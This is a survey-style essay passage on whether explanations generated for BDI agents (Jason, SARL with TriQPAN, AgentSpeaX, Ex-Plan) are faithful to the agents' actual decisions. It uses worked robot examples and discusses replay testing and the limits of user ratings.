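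These explanations do well on recorded states and on wording, but they can leave out why the agent chose one applicable plan over another. By default, Gwendolen takes the first applicable plan in the order the programmer wrote them. The explanation gives the selected plan's condition but not the order, so it would be the same whether one plan was applicable or several.

Koeman and colleagues evaluated the explanations only informally. They took sample explanations from a program that guides an unmanned aircraft between the legs of an oil rig and showed them to the program's developers, who confirmed that the explanations would be useful to the experts operating the aircraft.

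### One record, three levels

A programmer and a user may need different accounts of the same run. Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2025), in *A multi-level explainability framework for engineering and understanding BDI agents*, propose three levels. Their example is a robot that fetches beer for its owner but has to respect a limit of ten beers a day. When it refuses to bring another, the three accounts differ roughly as follows:

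| Level | Intended for | Account of the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation | Programmers | The agent selected a plan for the goal `has(owner,beer)` and sent a message |
| Design | Designers | The agent formed an intention to deal with a goal it could not achieve |
| Domain | Users | The robot could not satisfy the request because of the daily limit |

Yan and colleagues built the implementation and design levels for agents written in Jason, a widely used version of AgentSpeak. If one event explains another at the design level, they require the corresponding log entries to be linked in the same way. This prevents the simpler design-level explanation from contradicting the detailed implementation-level one.

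But the levels can agree and still omit the reason. The prototype explains an action by the intention behind it, and the intention by its goal. Its explanation for the robot's refusal is that the robot had an intention to achieve the goal `has(owner,beer)` using a plan named `p__3`. In plain English, the robot refused to bring beer because it wanted its owner to have beer. The robot actually refused because of the daily limit, which is in the plan's condition but not in the explanation. In a 2026 summary of the work, *A Multi-level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agents*, the researchers themselves call explaining events by goals a "trivial" first version.

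The same example shows how a correct log entry can mislead. One sample log of the refusal ends with the robot removing the goal `has(owner,beer)` "because the goal is achieved", although the owner got no beer. Jason presumably marks the goal as achieved once the failure-handling plan finishes. A Jason programmer might know this, but a user who read a literal translation of the entry would conclude that the robot thought it had delivered the beer.

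For programmers, the full record can be more useful than the explanations computed from it. Yan and colleagues deliberately introduced a bug by removing the line that makes the robot believe, after a delivery, that there is beer in the fridge. The robot then ordered beer again instead of bringing it. The ordinary output showed only the repeated deliveries, while the new log showed that the robot had chosen a plan whose condition was that the fridge had no beer. The researchers have not yet tested the tool with users.

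### Recording the comparison itself

None of these records shows how an agent compared its options. Rodriguez, Thangarajah and Davey (2024), in *Design Patterns for Explainable Agents (XAg)*, deal with this by asking programmers to write every decision in the same five steps, which they call TriQPAN:

1. **Trigger:** an event, such as a new goal, starts the decision.
2. **Query:** the agent looks up the beliefs it needs.
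3. **Process:** it works out what to do.
4. **Action:** it does it.
5. **Notify:** it reports the change and logs the trigger, the beliefs it looked up, the criteria and the chosen action.

They built the pattern into SARL, an agent programming language, so that agents with goals and plans log these decisions automatically. Because the log is a searchable database, a user can also ask about an agent's behavior over time, such as whether it always gets coffee within ten minutes of starting work.

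In their version of the coffee example, the agent gives each plan a rating by multiplying scores for quality and cost by 1 if the option is available or 0 if it is not:

```
kitchen: 0.3 (bad coffee)  × 1 (free) × 1 (staff card available) = 0.3
office:  0.5 (good coffee) × 1 (free) × 0 (Ann is out)           = 0
```

The shop also rated 0, so the agent went to the kitchen. The claim that the kitchen had the highest rating is faithful in this case, because the agent calculated the ratings and chose by them.

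The prototype answers that the kitchen had a rating of 30% and the other plans had 0%. Rodriguez and colleagues admit that this wording is obscure, and it is also easy to misread. A user could take the office's 0% to mean that the agent rates Ann's coffee poorly, although it scores her coffee higher than the kitchen's. The log contains the scores and the formula, so a better answer is possible.

The log can also be wrong about the criterion. In the published code, one line selects the plan with the highest rating, and a separate line writes "highest applicability" to the log. If a programmer changed how the agent selects plans but forgot to change the label, the agent would keep citing a criterion it no longer used.

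### Explaining an action that the agent repeats

Winikoff's earlier method explains an action by its place in a goal-plan tree. This causes trouble when a plan includes its own goal as a step, because the tree never ends, and the same action can occur many times for different reasons. In *AgentSpeaX* (2026), Winikoff and colleagues therefore attach a time to every explanatory factor:

```
D:(goal, t)         the agent was pursuing this goal from time t
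B:(condition, t)    the agent's beliefs satisfied this condition at time t
V:(P1 < P2, t)      the agent preferred plan P2 to plan P1 at time t
```

The method works with plan instances instead of the plans in the library. A plan instance is a copy of a plan, made when the agent selects that plan, with the time and the actual objects filled in. If the agent uses a plan five times, the trace contains five instances, each with the beliefs the agent held at that time.

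The test case is a cleaning robot that checks a series of locations. If there is no garbage, one plan moves it to the next location and starts the check again. If there is garbage, another plan has the robot pick it up and take it away. At time 1 the robot finds nothing and moves on, and at time 2 it finds garbage and picks it up.

When asked why the robot picked up the garbage at time 2, the program returns a list that includes the belief that there was garbage at time 2 and the belief that there was none at time 1. These beliefs would contradict each other without the times. The list also includes the fact that the robot could not use the plan for moving on at time 2, because that plan required there to be no garbage.

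A user might still find the answer strange. The absence of garbage at time 1 explains why the robot reached the place where it found some, but few people would give it as a reason for picking something up. The list also contains five "desires", and at least two of these, `checkslot_rec` and `checkslot_base`, are labels of plans that serve the single goal of checking the locations.

AgentSpeaX also lets agents ask one another for explanations through a new type of message. If an agent is asked about an action that is not in its trace at the stated time, it returns an empty answer, so it can't explain something it never did.

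### What AgentSpeaX assumes

AgentSpeaX assumes that each step appears in only one plan instance, so someone has to rename ambiguous steps. It uses an action's preconditions and effects only if they are explicitly available, and in ordinary AgentSpeak programs they often are not. It handles simple rules for deriving one belief from another, such as "a room with debris is dirty", but not rules that refer to themselves or depend on something being absent.

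Winikoff and colleagues argue that these limits may produce explanations with extra factors or too little detail, but never incorrect ones. This guarantee is useful for testing whether the cited states were recorded, but less useful for the other tests, because an extra factor may not have affected the choice and a missing detail may have decided it.

The demonstration is also not yet automated from start to finish. The researchers have written code that collects a trace from a running Jason agent, but not code that converts the trace into the form the explanation program needs, so they converted the cleaning robot's trace by hand. The explanation is therefore faithful to the converted trace, including any mistakes made in the conversion.

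### Why the robot ordered beer

Davies and Esfandiari, in *Ex-Plan* (2026), developed a method that looks for the moment when the alternative became impossible. They also use a robot that fetches beer. Its owner asks for one, and the robot goes to the fridge and orders five beers. The owner asks why it ordered beer instead of getting one from the fridge. In simplified form, the two plans that matter are:

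```
bringBeer : atFridge & beerInFridge & not holdingBeer ← open(fridge); get(beer); bringBeer
bringBeer : atFridge & not beerInFridge ← order(beer, 5)
```

Ex-Plan answers in four steps:

1. It finds the plan that produced the actual action. This is the ordering plan.
2. It finds a plan that contains the foil, "get beer". This is the fridge plan.
3. It compares their triggers and conditions, and keeps whatever only the foil's plan requires. The result is the belief that there is beer in the fridge.
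4. It searches the log backward for the last event that made this condition false. In the same reasoning cycle in which it ordered the beer, the robot had stopped believing that there was beer in the fridge.

Winikoff's contrastive method would give only the fact that there was no beer in the fridge. The event is more informative to an owner who remembers leaving a beer there, because it shows that the robot also believed the beer was there until it reached the fridge.

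Comparing the conditions exactly as described gives a second result, because only the fridge plan requires that the robot is not already holding a beer. Davies and Esfandiari do not list this result, but the omission does not affect the outcome. The robot was not holding a beer, so no event in the log made the condition false, and the last step would discard it.

The log is less clear about why the robot lost its belief about the beer. Only one plan in the program deletes that belief, but in the published excerpt the robot selects the plan one cycle after the belief disappears. Davies and Esfandiari infer that the robot perceived an empty fridge, which is plausible, but the excerpt records only the change in belief.

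### Where Ex-Plan guesses

In the beer example, only one plan contains the foil. When several plans do, Ex-Plan picks the one whose trigger and conditions most resemble those of the plan the agent used. Davies and Esfandiari assume that the user had this alternative in mind.

Suppose the robot could also get beer from a cellar, using a plan that requires it to be in the cellar and the cellar to be unlocked. One similarity measure that Davies and Esfandiari suggest is the number of requirements two plans share, divided by the number of different requirements across both. The fridge plan and the ordering plan share two out of five (0.4), the trigger and being at the fridge. The cellar plan and the ordering plan share one out of five (0.2). Ex-Plan's explanation would therefore be about the fridge, which would be true but wouldn't answer an owner who was wondering about the cellar.

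Even with the right plan, an explanation can stop before it reaches the underlying cause. In another example, a self-driving car turns left instead of right because of heavy traffic. Ex-Plan identifies the event as the removal of the car's belief that its route goes right, which does little more than restate the decision. Ex-Plan can trace the change of route back to the earlier traffic report only if the log connects the two.

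Davies and Esfandiari also point out that their method can't explain a choice between two plans that were both applicable. Nothing had made the other plan impossible, so the explanation depends on how the agent chooses between applicable plans. They demonstrated the method on three short programs, using an interpreter they wrote themselves, and did not test it on users.

### Same behavior, different reasons

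Rodriguez and colleagues describe agents built with TriQPAN as "explainable-by-design", and Davies and Esfandiari suggest something similar about BDI agents in general. It is a stronger claim that the explanations are faithful by design, though this may seem to follow because the beliefs and goals in them are the ones that drive the agent.

One difficulty is that differently organized programs can produce the same behavior. Harbers and colleagues illustrated this in 2010 with an action that can go in either of two places in a goal-plan tree without changing what the agent does. For example, a firefighter might always extinguish a fire, roll up the hose and report to headquarters, in that order. The programmer could make rolling up the hose the last step of "extinguish the fire" or a separate step of "handle the incident". If the action is explained by its parent goal, the firefighter rolled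 up the hose to extinguish the fire in one program and to handle the incident in the other.

Both answers are faithful, because each cites the goal that produced the action in its own program. The programs could behave differently if rolling up the hose failed. The first might try another way to extinguish a fire that was already out, while the second would not. But if nothing fails, an observer can't tell the programs apart, and the firefighter's stated purpose depends on how the programmer happened to structure the tree.

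Harbers and colleagues also suggested adding beliefs only to help explain actions. The programmer makes a piece of background knowledge a condition of an action and ensures that the agent always believes it. For example, the firefighter's plan for using foam could include the condition that foam smothers burning oil. Because this belief is constant, the condition never changes what the agent does, but a trainee who asks about the foam gets a useful explanation.

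This makes sense in a training game, where the aim is to teach. Harbers and colleagues acknowledge that their models need not resemble human reasoning as long as the explanations are useful. But "I used foam because it smothers burning oil" is a doubtful account of the agent's decision. The belief is in the trace, and the agent checked it, but the programmer could have left out both the belief and the condition that checks it without changing what the agent does in any run.

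### When "preferred" means "listed first"

The same problem is worse for valuings, the part of an explanation that users liked most in Winikoff's early studies. Winikoff's method infers them from the agent's choice, so it would report a preference whichever option the agent had chosen.

A Jason agent goes through its plans in the order they appear in the program and takes the first one whose condition holds, without checking the rest. So the explanation "I preferred the kitchen to the shop" may only mean that the kitchen plan came first.

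Jadex, another BDI platform, has a similar default. *Chapter 9. Plans*, from its guide, describes a priority setting that expresses how much the agent should favor a plan. By default, every plan has the same priority and Jadex takes the plans in order of appearance. Programmers can also have it choose at random between plans of equal priority, in which case "preferred" would describe a random choice.

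AgentSpeaX's general definition allows a preference to come from the order of the plans, among other sources, so "preferred" can mean "listed first". The version for Jason is stricter and produces a valuing only if the program contains additional information about preferences, so the order of the plans is not enough.

One point in favor of the general definition is that programmers often put the better plan first on purpose, so the order expresses a real ranking. But that ranking is the programmer's, and we can't tell from the file whether they thought about the order or simply wrote the kitchen plan first. "I use the kitchen whenever I can" would be faithful in either case, because it describes the agent's rule without implying that the agent compared anything.

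The stricter definition also has a drawback. If two plans were applicable and the explanation mentions neither a preference nor the order, it leaves out why the agent chose one over the other. An agent that follows a fixed order could include that in its explanation.

### Beliefs that the trace does not explain

A trace usually shows that an agent acquired a belief but not why its sensors produced it. In Koeman and colleagues' prototype, the chain of reasons ends at something the robot perceived. In Yan and colleagues' framework, a new perception has no explanation.

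This may not matter much with a simple sensor, but if a neural network identifies objects in a camera image, the most important part of the decision may come before the trace begins. "I stopped because there was an obstacle" is a faithful account of why the robot chose its plan for stopping, even if the network mistook a shadow for an obstacle, but it doesn't tell the user why the robot saw an obstacle.

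Learned components can also handle part of plan selection. The survey *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) lists research on agents that learn the conditions of their plans. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes NatBDI, an agent whose beliefs and plans are sentences in ordinary language. A language model determines whether the agent's beliefs imply a plan's condition. If the agent believes there are crumbs under the table, the model might classify the condition "the room is dirty" as true. A trace can record that output, but not why the model counted crumbs as dirt or whether it would have counted dust.

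*Contemporary Agent Technology* says the BDI structure gives such agents an explainable "skeleton". The structure does let users find out which plan the agent chose and which belief the model matched to the plan's condition, but the match itself is as hard to explain as any other output of the model.

### What a record can still rule out

Despite these gaps, a record of which plans the agent selected rules out many false explanations. If the beer robot says it ordered beer because it couldn't reach the fridge, the log contradicts it by showing that the robot was there. The log also rules out any explanation that cites a plan the robot never selected. The shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's stocking experiment also gave plausible reasons for their choice, but there was no log of their thinking to check those reasons against.

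The record also narrows down what remains unexplained. An engineer knows to examine the camera if the robot's answer depends on a perception, or how the agent chooses between plans if two were applicable. They might not know where to start with a system that stores no beliefs or plans.

The design of BDI agents makes their explanations unusually easy to check, but it does not guarantee that they are faithful. How easy they are to check depends on what the program logs, and on whether the explanation comes from that log or from a separate description that someone has to keep up to date.

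### Language models as speakers and as planners

Lists of factors like the cleaning robot's are hard to read, but a language model could turn them into ordinary English. Winikoff and colleagues plan to connect AgentSpeaX to ChatBDI, a system that uses language models to let people converse with BDI agents, so that ChatBDI can phrase the factors AgentSpeaX supplies.

If this works as intended, the reasons still come from the trace, and only the wording could be wrong. A model asked to explain the beer order might write that the robot noticed the fridge was empty and wanted to keep its owner from running out. The empty fridge is in the log, but the motive is a guess, since the program's goal was to get the owner a beer. The model might also change "the agent took the first applicable plan" to "the agent preferred this plan", because that is how people usually talk about choices.

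Koeman and colleagues' dictionary can't introduce this kind of mistake, because it only replaces program terms with fixed phrases. Developers who want more natural wording could check that every reason in the finished sentence corresponds to a factor on the list, and that negations and times are unchanged. They could automate this check, but a second language model could also get the comparison wrong.

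The difficulties are greater when a language model writes the plans. Winikoff and colleagues warn that such plans may be harder to trace because they "lack stable symbolic structure". If the model writes a plan while the agent is running, the trace can still record its condition, its steps and when the agent selected it. An explanation based on that record can be faithful about why the agent used the plan, but it can't show why the plan contains those steps.

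That is partly true of handwritten plans too, since the program doesn't include the programmer's reasons. But people can ask the programmer, and they can review the plans before the agent runs. Perhaps nobody has read a plan that the model wrote a second ago. Ex-Plan also assumes that the plan library stays the same after the agent starts, so it would need changes to handle an agent that gets new plans while running.

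One could also apply BDI explanations to agents that consist mainly of a language model. Yan and colleagues suggest in their 2026 summary that their framework could cover these agents, and that adding a layer of concepts such as beliefs and goals would make them easier to explain. But if the agent doesn't store beliefs and goals, the layer has to infer them from its behavior, much like Taylor and colleagues' outside explanations of simulated pilots. Nobody could then verify a cited belief by looking it up.

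### Removing a belief and choosing again

The most direct way to find out whether a belief affected a choice is to remove it and let the agent choose again. Debrief did this in 1994 to find a simulated pilot's reasons. The same procedure can test an explanation from another source. The tester restores the recorded state from just before the decision, removes or changes the cited belief, and reruns plan selection without carrying out any action.

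Winikoff distinguishes contrastive questions, which are about something the agent did, from counterfactual questions, which are about something it did not do. A replay checks the agent's answer to "why" by answering the counterfactual question of what the agent would have done without the belief it cited.

TriQPAN is well suited to this. Rodriguez and colleagues require each decision to depend only on its trigger and the information the agent looked up, so the same inputs must lead to the same action. They note that a decision can therefore be reproduced and verified against the log. Their two case studies give sample answers and don't include such a test, but they publish enough numbers for a reader to work through one.

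Suppose the agent says that it went to the kitchen because Ann was out. The tester changes the record so that Ann is in. The office then rates 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 0.5, which is higher than the kitchen's 0.3. The agent now goes to the office, so Ann's absence did affect the original choice.

Now suppose the agent says it went to the kitchen because the coffee there was free. The tester changes the kitchen's cost to "high", which has a score of 0.5. The kitchen's rating falls to 0.3 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.15, but the other two options still rate 0, so the agent goes to the kitchen anyway. The coffee was free, and the agent took the cost into account, but the cost made no difference in this run.

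The beer robot passes a similar test. If the tester restores its belief that there is beer in the fridge, the conditions of the fridge plan hold and those of the ordering plan do not. If the tester instead adds a belief that the robot is holding a beer, the robot would still order more, assuming it takes the first applicable plan, because the ordering plan comes before the plan for carrying a beer to the owner. This confirms that not holding a beer was not part of its reason for ordering.

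The method can also test a stated preference. If swapping the order of the kitchen and shop plans sends the agent to the shop, the order determined its choice, and the explanation "I preferred the kitchen" needs rewording.

### What a replay can get wrong

When either of two beliefs would have been enough to produce the agent's action, a tester who removes one belief at a time will miss the influence of both, as Debrief does. The tester has to remove such beliefs together. If the agent chooses partly at random, one rerun is weak evidence, so the tester has to compare many.

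Changing a single belief can also create a situation that could never occur. For example, a beer robot that believes both that the fridge has beer and that the stock is zero may behave in ways that don't help explain the original decision. To avoid this, the tester needs to know which beliefs are related and change them together.

Replay has a different weakness when it tests the beliefs that Harbers and colleagues proposed adding for explanation. If the tester removes the belief that foam smothers burning oil, the firefighter can't use the foam plan, because the programmer made that belief one of the plan's conditions. The replay would therefore count the belief as a real influence. To discover that the belief otherwise has no effect on the agent's behavior, the tester has to remove the condition from the program as well and check that the agent behaves as before.

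A replay tests only the agent's choice. It doesn't check whether a sensor was right or how the explanation is finally worded, so a tester could confirm every factor and still miss a misleading sentence.

### Why user ratings cannot settle the question

Suppose two agents both go to the kitchen and say, "I preferred the kitchen to the shop because its coffee is free." One compared the prices, but the other took the first plan in its program. People who see only the action and the explanation can't tell the agents apart, so they can't rate the faithful explanation differently from the false one.

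Ratings might even favor the wrong explanation. The second agent's true explanation would be that the kitchen plan came first in its program. Most people would probably find this less satisfying than a sensible remark about price, so a developer who relied on ratings would replace the true explanation with the false one.

Some studies may have no agent run to check the explanation against. Koeman and colleagues point out that in an early evaluation of valuings, researchers wrote the explanations by hand, following the rules of their method. The participants who imagined a phone assistant buying a bus ticket were also judging a described situation. Such studies can show what kind of explanation people want, but not whether a working agent would give it truthfully.

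Users can catch a false explanation when it conflicts with something they can see, such as when a robot says the fridge is empty but the open door shows a full shelf. They may also notice over many runs that the stated reason doesn't fit the behavior. Researchers can look for such mismatches by asking people to predict what the agent will do in a new situation. Someone who believes that the agent chose the kitchen because it cost nothing will expect it to go elsewhere if the kitchen starts charging, but an agent that simply takes the first plan on its list will still go to the kitchen. A wrong prediction can also come from misunderstanding a true explanation, so researchers would still have to check the program and its trace to find the cause.
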